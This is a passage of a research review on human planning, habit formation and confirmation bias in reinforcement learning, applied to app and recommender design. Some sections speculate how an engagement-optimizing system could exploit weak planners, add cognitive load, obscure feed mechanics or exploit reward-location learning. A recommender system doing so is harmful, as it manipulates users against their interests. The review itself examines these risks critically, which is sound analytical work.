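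The evidence on alcohol remains mixed. *Disorders of compulsivity* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a different game, which rewarded planning in some rounds and simple repetition in others. In the rounds that rewarded planning, 19 alcohol patients and 30 OCD patients planned less than healthy people, but 20 patients with depression did not. In the rounds that rewarded repetition, the alcohol patients planned more than healthy people. They may have had trouble matching their strategy to the situation, rather than a general failure to plan. The groups were small, and all the patients were on medication.

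### What 1.4% of the variance means

Group differences like these can be real and still say very little about any one person. Fox, Teckentrup and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive arbitration between candidate dimensions of psychopathology*, pooled five planning datasets with 4,990 people in total. They measured how well the compulsivity dimension predicts planning with a statistic called f², which compares the share of variation that a predictor explains, R², with the share left unexplained:

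f² = R² / (1 − R²)

The effect size was 0.014, which gives an R² of 0.014/1.014, so compulsivity accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in planning after adjusting for age, gender, education or IQ, and the other two dimensions. This corresponds to a correlation of about −0.12. The 17% drop in the 2016 sample sounds much larger because it describes an average, and individual planning scores vary widely around that average for other reasons.

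Grouping the symptoms better would hardly strengthen the link. Fox and colleagues generated 7,665 alternative dimensions from the same questionnaires, and the best of them predicted planning only marginally better than the original one. Noisy measurement accounts for some of the weakness. In *Model-Based Planning Deficits in Compulsivity Are Linked to Faulty Neural Representations*, people's planning scores from two halves of the task had a correlation of 0.71, and self-reported OCD symptoms are about as reliable. Correcting both measures for that much noise would raise the share of variation explained to just under 3%.

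A company that knew every user's planning score could pick out the lowest tenth. If planning and compulsivity both follow bell curves with a correlation of −0.12, about 14% of these users would be in the most compulsive tenth, compared with 10% of users picked at random. The company would also miss 86% of the most compulsive tenth. A regulator who used the task to screen for vulnerable people would have the same problem.

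A system that adapts to its users could exploit weak planners even though planning scores identify them poorly. For example, it could send a prompt late at night and record who responds. Such data would probably identify susceptible users much better than a psychological trait could, although finding a rare group takes a large sample.

### Does the task measure what it seems to?

The hardest objection is that players may misunderstand the game. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, found that people given more detailed instructions made mainly model-based choices, with little or no simple model-free influence. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* explains how the usual result could arise. A player may plan carefully with a wrong idea of the game, and the standard analysis will classify her as partly model-free.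 For example, someone who chooses left and finds a coin on the blue screen might decide that the odds have flipped and that left now leads to blue. She would then choose left again to get back to the coin, as a model-free learner would.

Perhaps compulsive people only misunderstand the task more often. The study of neural representations, which recorded people's brain waves during the task, is consistent with this, since it links compulsive people's weaker planning to how their brains represent the task's structure. The difference matters a lot for treatment, because a clear explanation should help someone who misunderstands the task but may do nothing for someone who understands it and doesn't use that understanding. It matters less for exploitation, because both people keep making a choice that doesn't get them what they want.

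The task can also overstate planning. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, simulated players that could not plan at all and got planning scores above zero. This happened when one screen gave rewards much more often than the other, for instance 80% of the time against 20%. If left usually leads to the better screen, a model-free player learns to prefer left. Suppose she has tried both choices equally often so far. Among her rewarded rounds, 80% of those with a common transition began with left, but only 20% of those with a rare transition did. Because she is more likely to repeat left anyway, she will repeat her first choice more often after rewarded common transitions than after rewarded rare ones, and so seem to respond to the transition.

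Feher da Silva and Hare show that researchers can correct for this by accounting for the first choice and the screen. In the original task, the chances of winning a coin drift independently, so neither screen stays better for long. The problem should therefore be small unless the drift is very slow.

In *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019), Morris and Cushman tested whether apparently model-free players are instead carrying out planned sequences. A player might choose "left, then the upper symbol" as a single move and carry it out without looking at the color of the screen. If that brought a coin, she would repeat the sequence, including its first step. Morris and Cushman replaced the coin with payoffs from −5 to 5, so that the two explanations predicted different choices, and found that people use both model-free learning and action sequences.

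*Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues, 2026) is the best reply to the argument about instructions. In the study, 504 people chose between colors that appeared at random on the left or right of the screen. They were told that only the color mattered, and they had to get a perfect score on a quiz about the rules before they could start. About half also got a story in which a wizard was buying colored leaves, because stories had worked well in the earlier experiments on instructions. Players still returned to the same side about 4% more often after a reward than after none, even when the next pair of colors was new. The story made no real difference.

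Ben-Artzi and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalyzed data from 50 people who had played Feher da Silva and Hare's own story version of the two-step task. The pattern also persisted through three days of practice in another 158 people. Those who learned most about the irrelevant feature earned less. People can evidently understand a game and still learn the wrong thing from its rewards. The effect is small, though, and these findings don't show that this kind of learning causes compulsion.

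If a reward makes people favor the place where they found it, a company could put a good story in one corner of an app's screen for a week and then put an advertisement there. Users might then tap the ad slightly more often, even if they knew that position was unrelated to quality. None of these experiments tested this in an app.

### Weak planning is not the same as strong habits

In Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues' samples, scores on the model-free part of the task were unrelated to every symptom they measured, including compulsive behavior, even though compulsive behavior looks like habit. Earlier work had also found that these scores didn't predict how people behave in outcome devaluation, the standard test for habit, while scores on the planning part did.

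One of the reviewers' main complaints about Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues' paper was that if the task can't detect habits, it can't show that compulsion comes from a failure of planning rather than an excess of habit. In the final version, Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues accepted that the task seems insensitive to habits that form slowly, and called for a better measure. The subtitle of Voon and colleagues' paper, "a common bias towards learning habits", therefore goes further than its data. Daw and colleagues also saw no drift toward habit over their 201 rounds.

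A low planning score might even be sensible. In simulations from *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, planning didn't improve a player's accuracy in the original task, so someone who dislikes mental effort has little reason to plan. In *Incentives Boost Model-Based Control Across a Range of Severity*, Patzelt, Kool and colleagues (2019) varied the rewards in a related task for 839 online workers. Larger rewards made people plan more, and no symptom or trait they measured prevented this. People with many symptoms often planned less overall, but they evidently could plan more when the rewards were larger.

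This reply helps the theory less than it might seem, because it implies that weak planning is partly a matter of motivation. But it is useful for understanding apps, where so little is at stake in each visit that even people who manage their finances very carefully have little reason to plan.

In *Using smartphones to optimise and scale-up the assessment of model-based planning*, Donegan, Brown and colleagues (2023) turned the task into a phone game about shooting diamonds, partly to make it less tedious and partly because the link with compulsivity is small and may depend on details of the design. The link seems to hold in more than one design, since it was statistically significant in each of the five datasets that Fox and colleagues pooled, which used different versions of the task.

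### Which comes first?

Weak planning might lead to compulsion, compulsion might weaken planning, or something else might cause both. The gambling study makes drug damage a less likely explanation, but it can't rule out that years of gambling changed how people make decisions. The gamblers' weaker planning also didn't necessarily reflect a poor ability to plan. Wyckmans and colleagues point out that the gamblers may have brought mistaken beliefs about chance into the game.

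General mental ability and effort are plausible common causes of weak planning and compulsive behavior. In the 285 patients, more compulsive people also did worse on tests of abstract reasoning and mental flexibility, so they had difficulty with more than planning. In the 2016 study, agreeing with statements like "I do not like puzzles" predicted a low planning score. A low score therefore probably reflects a lack of interest in the task more than any weakness in daily life. Older people planned less but reported fewer symptoms of every kind, so weak planning alone can't be enough to make someone compulsive.

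Studies that follow people outside the laboratory have had mixed results. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (Ebrahimi, Musial et al., 2025) tracked 67 people with alcohol use disorder for up to a year. Participants regularly reported on their phones how much they had drunk and whether they meant to cut down. Those who had planned more in a version of the two-step task were better at drinking less when they intended to, but planning was unrelated to how severe their disorder was.

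Dück, Overmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control*, asked 236 people about their desires eight times a day for a week. The strength of a desire and how much it conflicted with the person's goals predicted whether the person gave in, but the model-based weight w did not. More compulsive people reported more desires and more conflicts, but were no more likely to act on a given desire.

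These results are compatible if planning helps people carry out a particular resolution but does little against temptation in general. Planning would then be more relevant to the commuter who has resolved to read less news than to one who has never thought about it. But the drinking study was small, and both studies are correlational. Neither they nor Patzelt and colleagues tested whether making people plan more makes them less compulsive, which is the experiment needed to support the causal claim. It would also help to measure compulsive behavior as it happens, as *Experience sampling reveals habitual and transdiagnostic properties of compulsivity* does for phone checking and other behaviors.

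### Getting in the way of anyone's planning

Instead of finding users who plan poorly, a system could weaken ordinary users' planning for a few seconds by giving them too much to think about. Lei and Solway (2022), in *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, note that earlier experiments linked both stress and mental load to reduced planning in tasks of this kind. An app could add load with a countdown, several notifications at once, or a question that interrupts a user who is about to leave. These are inferences from laboratory tasks in which experimenters imposed the load and people were trying to win coins.

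In Lei and Solway's own analysis of four datasets, planning influenced choices less when its values differed more from the model-free values. If this also holds outside the laboratory, planning would be weakest when people most need it, such as when an app that has rewarded someone for months has just stopped being worth her time. The evidence is correlational, and they could not rule out that the effect came from the size of the difference between the options rather than the disagreement between the two systems.

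A system could also hide the link between an action and its outcome. In one experiment in *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, researchers told 21 people that their choice of a colored shape would affect what they saw next, but not whether the color or the shape mattered. On average, these people showed no sign of planning (p = 0.74), though they still repeated choices that had brought rewards. The experiment was small, but it directly tested what happens when people don't know how their actions work. In support of this result, Hare and Feher da Silva found that people planned more when they got a better explanation.

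Recommenders routinely hide how a user's actions affect her feed. She can't tell whether it filled up with diet videos because she watched one to the end, paused on another, or searched for a recipe, so she can't work out what to do differently. She can still learn from rewards, and will keep doing whatever she was doing when a good video appeared. The company may not intend to confuse her, but if users who understand the feed spend less time on it, training the recommender to increase time spent would favor changes that keep the feed hard to understand.

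People may even learn to stop planning. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) conclude in *When models matter* that people plan more or less depending on what their surroundings demand. A feed that provides something tolerable whatever the user does demands little planning. Whether using one would also lead her to plan less for the rest of her evening is untested.

Unlike these tactics, delaying the costs also works on people who plan well. None of the two-step experiments tested it, because participants saw a missing coin within seconds. Under the discounting formula from the first section, with k = 0.25 per hour, a loss worth 6 counts as 6 if it comes immediately but only as 2 if it comes eight hours later. Even a planner who foresees the loss correctly therefore gives it a third of its weight. A model-free learner may also blame the wrong thing for the loss, because by the time she feels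 tired the next morning, she has done many other things since she opened the app.

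## Habits and the cues that trigger them

A commuter may open her news app simply because she has sat down on the train. According to the usual theory, repeating this action teaches her to link opening the app with the stories it brings, and also to link the train seat with opening the app. Each rewarded repetition in the same setting strengthens the second link. Once it is strong enough, the seat can trigger the action even if she no longer wants the stories. Planning can still hold the action back, so a person may have a habit that rarely shows in their behavior.

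If the theory is right, a company that wants return visits benefits from building habits, because habitual users keep coming back even after the product gets worse. A system trained to increase return visits might then learn to keep the setting stable and encourage frequent repetition. But the theory rests largely on experiments with rats, and psychologists have had great trouble showing in the laboratory that repetition makes people persist in this way.

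### Two tests for a habit

Adams and Dickinson devised the standard test of habit, outcome devaluation, for rats that had learned to press a lever for food pellets. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains that experimenters first make the pellets worthless, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by making them sick after eating them. They then return the rats to the lever but deliver no pellets, so the rats can't learn anything new from the results of pressing. Moderately trained rats press less once they no longer want the food, but extensively trained rats keep pressing.

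The other test, contingency degradation, leaves the reward as good as ever but changes whether the action brings it. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, measured the connection as a difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(reward if you act) − P(reward if you don't)

In their task, people could press a key once a second for two minutes. The last two columns show roughly how many rewards a player could expect:

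| Phase | Chance if she presses | Chance if she doesn't | ΔP | Always pressing | Never pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 60% | 0% | +0.6 | 72 | 0 |
| Test | 60% | 90% | −0.3 | 72 | 108 |

In the test phase, someone who presses out of habit earns a third less than someone who sits still.

A person who keeps acting the same way in either test may have a strong habit, but she may also be planning poorly, still want the reward, or not have noticed that anything changed. The evidence for habit is therefore much stronger if people with more practice adjust less than people with little practice.

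### How long everyday habits take to form

The best-known figures on habit formation come from Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*. They recruited 96 volunteers, mostly postgraduate students, who each chose a healthy action to do once a day, linked to a fixed event, such as drinking a bottle of water with lunch. For 12 weeks the volunteers reported on a website whether they had done it and how far they agreed with statements like "I do without thinking". Their agreement ratings gave a score from 0 to 42 for how automatic the action had become.

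Lally and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's scores:

y = a − b × exp(−c × day)

Here a is the plateau, b is the distance from the starting score to the plateau, and c sets how fast the score approaches the plateau. With the reported median values (a = 35, b = 30 and c = 0.042), the score starts at 5 and reaches about 13 after one week, 18 after two, 26 after four and 32 after eight. The first week adds nearly eight points and the eighth week adds one, so early repetitions raise the score much more than later ones.

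The curve fitted well for only 39 of the 82 people who supplied enough data. Those 39 took a median of 66 days to come within 5% of their plateau, with a range from 18 to 254. The study lasted 84 days, so any longer times are projections. People whose scores didn't fit the curve had often performed the action less regularly, even though they had volunteered to form a habit. After a single missed day, the score dropped by only 0.29 points on average and had recovered by the next day if the person resumed.

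These figures measure how automatic an action felt. Lally and colleagues didn't test whether people kept acting once the outcome became worthless, so someone could score highly and still stop at once if the water tasted bad. They also studied actions that people chose for themselves and did once a day. The study therefore doesn't show whether an app that someone opens fifty times a day would become automatic in far fewer than 66 days, or whether the number of days matters more than the number of visits.

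### Thousands of key presses with no visible habit

De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits through practice and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks. Some had two practice trials with each signal and others had 33. The researchers then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told the students so. Extra practice did not make students more likely to keep pressing the pedal that had protected that wrist. A version with loud noises instead of shocks gave the same result, as did a game with points.

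The last two attempts copied a 2009 experiment by Tricomi and colleagues, then the only published demonstration that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. People pressed keys to earn two snacks, ate as much as they wanted of one, and then had another chance to press for both. In the second attempt, the group with one day of training had pressed about 2,100 times on average, and the group with three days about 11,400 times. Both groups then pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, by similar amounts.

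De Wit and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have been too short or too concentrated. They also suggest that healthy people may form habits in these tasks but easily override them, in which case the tests mainly measure planning. Earlier studies in which people with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding after the outcome was devalued would then be further evidence of weak planning rather than stronger habits.

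Molinero and colleagues hoped that contingency degradation would succeed where devaluation had failed. They ran three experiments, with 50, 57 and 147 students, and gave each student several times as much practice with one shape on the screen as with another. During training in the largest experiment, students pressed in about 91% of the available seconds for both shapes. When pressing became counterproductive, the rate fell to 40% for the heavily practiced shape and 38% for the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

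Many of the students who kept pressing in these tests still believed that pressing helped, so they were probably mistaken rather than acting out of habit. The procedure may also have discouraged habits, because after each two-minute block the students had to judge whether their pressing had produced or prevented the rewards, and few people evaluate everyday behavior such as checking their phone that often.

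### Deliberate actions that look like habits

Two later replications of the snack experiment, led by Pool and by Gera, also found no effect of longer training. But most people in both studies had hardly adjusted after devaluation, and the researchers concluded that the task might create habits within a single day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, propose a simpler explanation. People who were full of chocolate knew they would want it again tomorrow and didn't have to eat their winnings on the spot, so it was sensible to keep collecting them.

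To prevent this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money. They trained 107 students for one day or three, then announced that one of the two rewards now meant a loss. Both groups pressed much less for that reward. A statistical sorting procedure classified 71 of the students as having clearly adjusted, including 40 of the 52 trained for three days but only 31 of the 55 trained for one day. Habit theory predicts that longer training should make students less likely to adjust.

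Students who still rated the devalued reward as fairly pleasant changed their behavior less. The correlation between how well the devaluation had worked and how far they adjusted was 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalyzed the two snack replications and found correlations of 0.20 and 0.28. Weak devaluation evidently accounts for some of the apparent habits, but correlations this modest leave most of the differences between people unexplained.

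They also found a flaw in the score that all three studies used to sort people. It measures the drop in pressing, so someone who pressed very little at first could stop completely and still count as insensitive to the outcome. A company could make the same mistake with its usage logs if it assumed that the users whose visits fell least after a feature got worse were the habitual ones.

### Less than half a second to respond

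If planning usually hides habits, giving people less time to plan should reveal them. Hardwick and colleagues found this in an earlier experiment. People practiced responses for up to 20 days and then learned that some of the correct responses had changed. Those with more practice made the old response more often, but only when they had very little time to prepare.

Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, checked whether devaluation would give the same result. For six days, people learned whether to respond to each of four colored buildings with a phone or a bicycle. Each correct response earned points and a picture of either a face or a landscape. After 1,440 practice trials, 29 people learned that one type of picture was now worthless and that they should not respond to the buildings that led to it. Another 28 learned that two buildings now required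 the other response, a change called remapping. Everyone had to respond in time with a tone that came between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds after the building appeared.

In the remapping test, people often made the old response when they had less than half a second to respond, and these errors fell by 28 percentage points when people had more than 1.1 seconds. In the devaluation test, by contrast, responses to the worthless pictures rose slightly with more time, mostly because two people seemed to be following the instructions in reverse.

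Time pressure also made people respond less overall, even when a response would have earned them a picture they still wanted. Rafei and colleagues therefore calculated an index that compares responses to the two types of building, with higher values indicating more habit-like behavior. On this index, both tests showed the expected drop when people had more time, but the drop was much larger in the remapping test (from 0.50 to 0.10) than in the devaluation test (from 0.38 to 0.32).

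One reason may be that doing nothing is easier than replacing one practiced action with another. Another may be that people had partly forgotten what they were working for. Before training, they correctly matched 93% of buildings with their pictures, but by the last day this had fallen to 79%. The researchers reminded them of the matches before the test, but they may not have retained them. Rafei and colleagues had no group with little practice, so they can't show how many of the fast errors came from training and how many from haste.

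On this evidence, practice seems to give people fast, automatic responses, but most people can suppress them within a second when they understand that something has changed. Devaluation tests that give people plenty of time will therefore miss many habits. A practiced tap on a familiar icon may be too quick to suppress, though none of these experiments measured one.

### A phone game that did produce habits

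Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, ran the experiment on people's own phones instead of in a laboratory. In their game, Space Gold, players sent a spaceship to a distant planet. Opening the game cost one unit of gold, which was worth real money. The player then pressed the lower and upper halves of the screen in turn and found 15 units about a third of the time. Each visit took eight to ten seconds. People could play whenever they liked but had to open the game at least five times a day, and a typical player opened it about 50 times a day.

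Players stored their gold in a warehouse that a cargo ship emptied every night. On the third day for one group and the tenth day for two others, players read a message after a few visits that the warehouse was full. Any more gold found that day would be worthless, and each visit would still cost a unit. Clouds hid the results of the digging, so players had to rely on the message. The day before, they had read a similar message that the warehouse was only half full, which provided a normal day for comparison.

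The 133 players responded differently depending on how long they had been playing. In Gera and colleagues' statistical model, visits after the announcement fell to about 12% of the previous day's level after short training, and to about 23% and 28% in the two groups with long training. The laboratory studies had failed to find this effect of training length. The difference may have come from spreading practice over ten ordinary days, having only one action to learn, or using a device that people already pick up throughout the day.

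Even so, players with long training cut their visits by more than 70%, and a week of extra practice did not make most of them play automatically. The share of people who stopped completely was no lower after long training than after short training. Some who returned may have been making sure they met the five-visit minimum. The habit effect appears only in the model of how many visits people made, and other researchers still need to replicate it.

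### High engagement is not evidence of habit

The people who played most were better at stopping when the gold lost its value than the people who played least. Gera and colleagues scored how well each player adjusted to the full warehouse, where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means stopping entirely. The quarter of players with the most visits on the day before scored about 0.45 higher than the quarter with the fewest, even though they had practiced more and collected more rewards, which should have strengthened their habits.

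Gera and colleagues suggest that strong motivation may help people resist a habit, or act on their goals once they no longer want the result. Someone who opens a game a hundred times a day for money also has a strong reason to notice when the money stops. But the finding about engagement is less certain than the effect of training. The individual scores averaged 0.47 after short training and 0.45 after long training, so they did not show the habit effect found in the main analysis. In the test they had planned in advance, which included only players with long training, the researchers found no reliable link between engagement and the scores. The score of someone who plays rarely also depends on only a few visits.

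The result still shows that a company or its critics can't tell from how much people use an app whether they have lost control. The commuter who opens her news app twenty times during an election may stop the day after, while someone who opens it once each morning may go on for years without enjoying it. To tell them apart, an observer has to see what each does when the app stops being worth opening.

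Scores from the two-step task can't replace that observation. In Gera and colleagues' study, players' planning scores did not predict how well they adjusted to the full warehouse, although such scores had predicted responses to devaluation in earlier studies. Players who relied more on model-free learning adjusted better.

### Cues that work without a habit

A cue can also make people more likely to take an action they have never practiced in its presence, an effect psychologists call Pavlovian-instrumental transfer. In a typical experiment, people learn to press a left key for popcorn and a right key for M&Ms. Separately, they learn that a certain picture comes before popcorn. When they later see the picture while choosing between the keys, they press the left one more often.

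De Wit and colleagues note that the effect persists when people have just eaten their fill of the snack. Without the picture, they press less for the snack they no longer want. The effect appears after very little training, so a cue doesn't need 66 days of repetition to gain this influence. If the effect carries over to phones, a buzz that has come to signal good stories could draw the commuter back in her first week, even on a morning when she has had enough news.

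Some of these results may have a more ordinary explanation. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe smokers who continued to respond to tobacco cues after they had just smoked. The smokers knew they would want another cigarette later, so they may have decided to stock up. A notification may likewise remind someone of something they want, and an increase in visits after notifications doesn't show whether habit or desire caused it.

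The setting can affect whether people act on a habit. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the movies ate more stale popcorn than others did in a cinema, but not in a meeting room. The popcorn was equally bad in both places, so taste alone can't explain the difference. However, the researchers asked people about their existing habits instead of creating new ones, so people with strong popcorn habits may have differed from the others in other ways.

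### Urges to check the phone

*Experience sampling reveals habitual and transdiagnostic properties of compulsivity* (Teckentrup et al., 2026) provides the most detailed record of phone checking. It compares the habit account of compulsion, in which a cue triggers an urge to act, with the view that people act to relieve distressing thoughts or anxiety. The researchers followed 179 people for six weeks. Of these, 64 tracked compulsive phone checking, and the rest tracked binge eating or compulsions such as cleaning and checking locks. Three times a day, participants reported in an app how much time they had spent on the behavior in the past two hours, whether they had felt an urge to start, and how they had been feeling.

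Urges had the strongest link with the behavior, with a coefficient of 0.61, compared with 0.21 for distressing thoughts and 0.15 for anxiety. The coefficient for urges was similar among phone checkers alone (0.63). Boredom was more strongly linked to phone checking than to the other compulsions. Urges also weakly predicted how much of the behavior people reported at the next assessment, five hours later (0.09). Trying to resist was the only other state that predicted later behavior (0.05), perhaps because people resist when they already feel drawn to act.

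These results fit the cue-and-urge account better than the idea that people check their phones mainly to calm anxiety. But Teckentrup and colleagues did not record cues, so they can't say what triggered the urges, and people can feel urges toward things they value highly as well as things they do automatically. Another limitation is that the strong link of 0.61 comes from answers given at the same moment about the same two hours, so someone who remembers checking her phone a lot may conclude that she must have felt an urge.

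The sample also raises doubt, because only 123 of the more than 2,000 members of the public who signed up met the requirements, which included completing at least half of the assessments. The phone checkers all came from this group and had an average age of 52, so they may have little in common with heavy users in their teens. The study also sent them notifications on the phones they were trying not to check.

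### Habit and addiction on social media

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song temporarily paid people to use social media less. Their use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that using social media now makes people want to use it more later. Economists call this habit formation, but their definition is broader than the one in the laboratory tests because it doesn't require people to continue with something they no longer value. People also used social media substantially less when they could limit their own future screen time. From a model fitted to these results, the economists estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

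*Social motivations' limited influence on habitual behavior* (2023), by the psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood, comes closer to testing habit in the stricter sense. It reports that other people's reactions influence infrequent posters but have little effect on those who post often and habitually. If this is right, the link between likes and posting that Lindström and colleagues measured may weaken as posting becomes a habit. Frequent posting may then be insensitive to rewards, even though frequent visits to Space Gold showed no such insensitivity. The difference may arise because the game paid cash and had run for less than two weeks.

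Anderson and Wood also argue that people often mistake habits for addictions. In *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (2025), about 18% of a sample of American Instagram users agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only about 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. People who thought of their use as an addiction also felt less in control of it. They may therefore see little point in trying to break the habit by changing the settings in which they use the app. A habit can waste an hour a day without causing any clinical symptoms, so a low rate of addiction doesn't mean there is little harm.

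One common way to change a habit is to make an if-then plan, such as "if I sit down on the train, I will take out my book". *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* describes an experiment in which such plans disrupted a response that people had practiced for five days in the laboratory, but did not break their smoking habits. Results from newly trained habits may therefore make everyday ones look easier to break than they are.

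### What a system could control

An app's maker can choose when notifications arrive, and habit theory suggests two ways this could help users form habits. Lally and colleagues asked people to link their new behavior to an event instead of a time of day, because a person who relies on the time has to keep track of the clock. A notification is an event that can happen at any time, so the user doesn't have to watch the clock. It can also be the same cue on the train, at work and in bed, so a user might form a habit that doesn't depend on one place. None of the habit experiments compared different notification times. Gera and colleagues sent everyone reminder emails at 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., which kept timing from affecting the comparison between groups but left its effect unknown.

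Gera and colleagues also can't say whether keeping the game's icon in one place strengthened players' habits, because they told every player where to put it and asked for a screenshot as proof. Normally the user decides where the icon goes, but the company controls the layout inside the app. If stable settings build habits, an optimizing system that constantly rearranged the app's screen to win more clicks could weaken the habits that bring people back. It would learn to keep the layout stable only if its training measured visits over weeks.

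Autoplay starts the next video without any action from the viewer, so she can keep watching without a habit of pressing "next". A viewer who no longer wants the videos has to act to stop them, whereas people in the devaluation tests who no longer wanted a reward only had to do nothing, which most of them managed. It is hard to estimate from the habit experiments how many people would fail to stop, because none of the experiments rewarded people for doing nothing and then required an action to quit.

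## Learning more from confirmation than from correction

Someone may keep returning to an app out of habit, or because she has learned to overrate it. The value update in the first section used one learning rate for every outcome. Several experiments suggest that people have two, a higher one for outcomes that support the choice they just made and a lower one for outcomes that count against it. A person who learns this way will become too sure of her choice even when the evidence for and against it is evenly balanced.

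### Two learning rates

Suppose a person chooses between two options and then sees what both of them paid. Let α_con be her learning rate for confirming outcomes and α_dis her rate for disconfirming ones:

| | Better than expected (r > V) | Worse than expected (r < V) |
|---|---|---|
| Option she chose | V ← V + α_con(r − V) | V ← V + α_dis(r − V) |
| Option she passed up | V ← V + α_dis(r − V) | V ← V + α_con(r − V) |

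The rates swap places in the second row because a good result from the option she passed up suggests that she chose wrongly.

Say the commuter reads one news app and a colleague reads another, and they compare notes at work. Each app has a good story on half of all mornings. Both values start at 0.5, with α_con = 0.4 and α_dis = 0.1:

| Morning | Her app | Colleague's app | V (hers) | V (colleague's) |
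|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good story | Nothing | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | Nothing | Good story | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 3 | Nothing | Good story | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 4 | Good story | Nothing | 0.74 | 0.26 |

The apps have done equally well, but with β = 5 she would now choose her own app 92% of the time. With a single learning rate of 0.25, the values would be 0.51 and 0.49, and she would choose her own 53% of the time.

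More mornings would not correct the error. If she stays with her app, her estimate of its value fluctuates around the level given by the earlier formula for undersized dopamine dips, V = p / [p + d(1 − p)]. Here p is 0.5 and d is α_dis/α_con, or 0.25, which gives 0.8 for her app. Swapping the two learning rates gives 0.2 for her colleague's app.

Lefebvre and colleagues reported in 2017 that people learn more from good surprises than from bad ones. Their participants saw only the results of their own choices, so the finding could reflect either a liking for good news in general or a liking for news that they had chosen well. Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues separated these explanations in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (2017). They ran two experiments with 20 people each, who made 192 choices between pairs of symbols that won or lost a point. In the second experiment,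 people also saw the result of the symbol they had not chosen, and they learned more from its losses than from its wins, which is the opposite of what a general liking for good news would produce.

When one symbol was reliably better, the people with the largest asymmetry chose as well as everyone else, but they were slower to switch when the odds reversed halfway through. They also developed stronger preferences among symbols with identical odds.

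### Repeating a choice for its own sake

These people may simply have tended to repeat their choices, whatever the results. Researchers model this tendency with a second quantity, C, which records how often and how recently a person has chosen an option:

C(chosen) ← C + τ(1 − C)

C(other) ← C + τ(0 − C)

The parameter τ sets how quickly C changes, and φ sets how strongly C affects the next choice. If τ is 0.5 and someone picks the same option three times in a row, that option's C rises from 0 to 0.875. With φ = 1.5, she would then pick it again 79% of the time even if she valued both options equally.

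If people learn more from confirmation, a company can strengthen a preference by supplying occasional wins or praise, because these will outweigh the disappointments. If people merely repeat what they chose before, the company needs to win their first few choices, and later feedback matters less.

Palminteri and colleagues had considered people's tendency to repeat choices, but their model included only the most recent choice. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, used a model that also included earlier choices and ran a similar task online with 143 people. The usual analysis showed a strong asymmetry, which disappeared once the model allowed the tendency to repeat to build up over several choices. In Palminteri and colleagues' own data, the asymmetry disappeared from the first experiment and shrank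 in the second. A third dataset, from 16 people doing a different task, showed a real asymmetry in the opposite direction, with more learning from bad surprises.

Palminteri's reply, *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2022), reanalyzed nine experiments with 363 people. Accounting for people's tendency to repeat choices reduced the estimated confirmation bias, but the bias remained in most experiments and in the pooled data.

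That did not settle the matter, because repetition can look like asymmetric learning even in the combined model. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025), in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, simulated people who repeated their choices but learned equally from all outcomes. The model fitted to their choices still showed a confirmation bias. In one common design, the false bias took about 7,000 choices per person to disappear, but such experiments usually collect 200 to 400.

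Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore calculated how much false bias each of ten published experiments would produce and checked whether the observed bias was larger. The observed bias was larger in five of the ten, or four by another common measure. The pooled bias was still clearly larger than repetition could explain (p < 0.001), so people probably learn more from confirmation. However, the ten experiments come from the same four studies that Palminteri reanalyzed, so the two analyses are not independent evidence.

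The pooled difference between the two learning rates was only about 0.1, compared with 0.3 in the commuter's example. With rates of 0.3 and 0.2, the values of her two apps would stay near 0.6 and 0.4, and she would choose her own app about 73% of the time, which is still a noticeable preference when the apps are equally good.

Vidal-Perez and colleagues propose a more direct test of the asymmetry, in which people learn about two good options and two poor ones, with one of each pair more variable than the other. People who learn more from confirmation should later prefer the less variable poor option and the more variable good option, because the good option's best results made a strong impression. A tendency to repeat past choices would not produce either preference. So far the researchers have tried the design only in simulations.

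Some evidence avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on repeated choices. *Neurocognitive biases from the lab to real life* (Vandendriessche and Palminteri, 2023) describes a study in which university students were more likely to revise their grade expectations after a better-than-expected result than after a worse-than-expected one. Because the students were not choosing between options, this could reflect a preference for good news rather than for confirmation. According to *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry*, the direction of the asymmetry is still disputed across different kinds of task.

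### When the asymmetry helps

Overrating an option can be useful if it really is better. Suppose the commuter's app has a good story on 75% of mornings and her colleague's on 25%. With equal learning rates, the two values would hover around 0.75 and 0.25, and she would choose the better app 92% of the time. With rates of 0.4 for confirmation and 0.1 for correction, the values would hover around 0.92 and 0.08, and she would choose it about 99% of the time. Her beliefs are less accurate, but the exaggerated difference makes her less likely to switch at random or after one bad morning.

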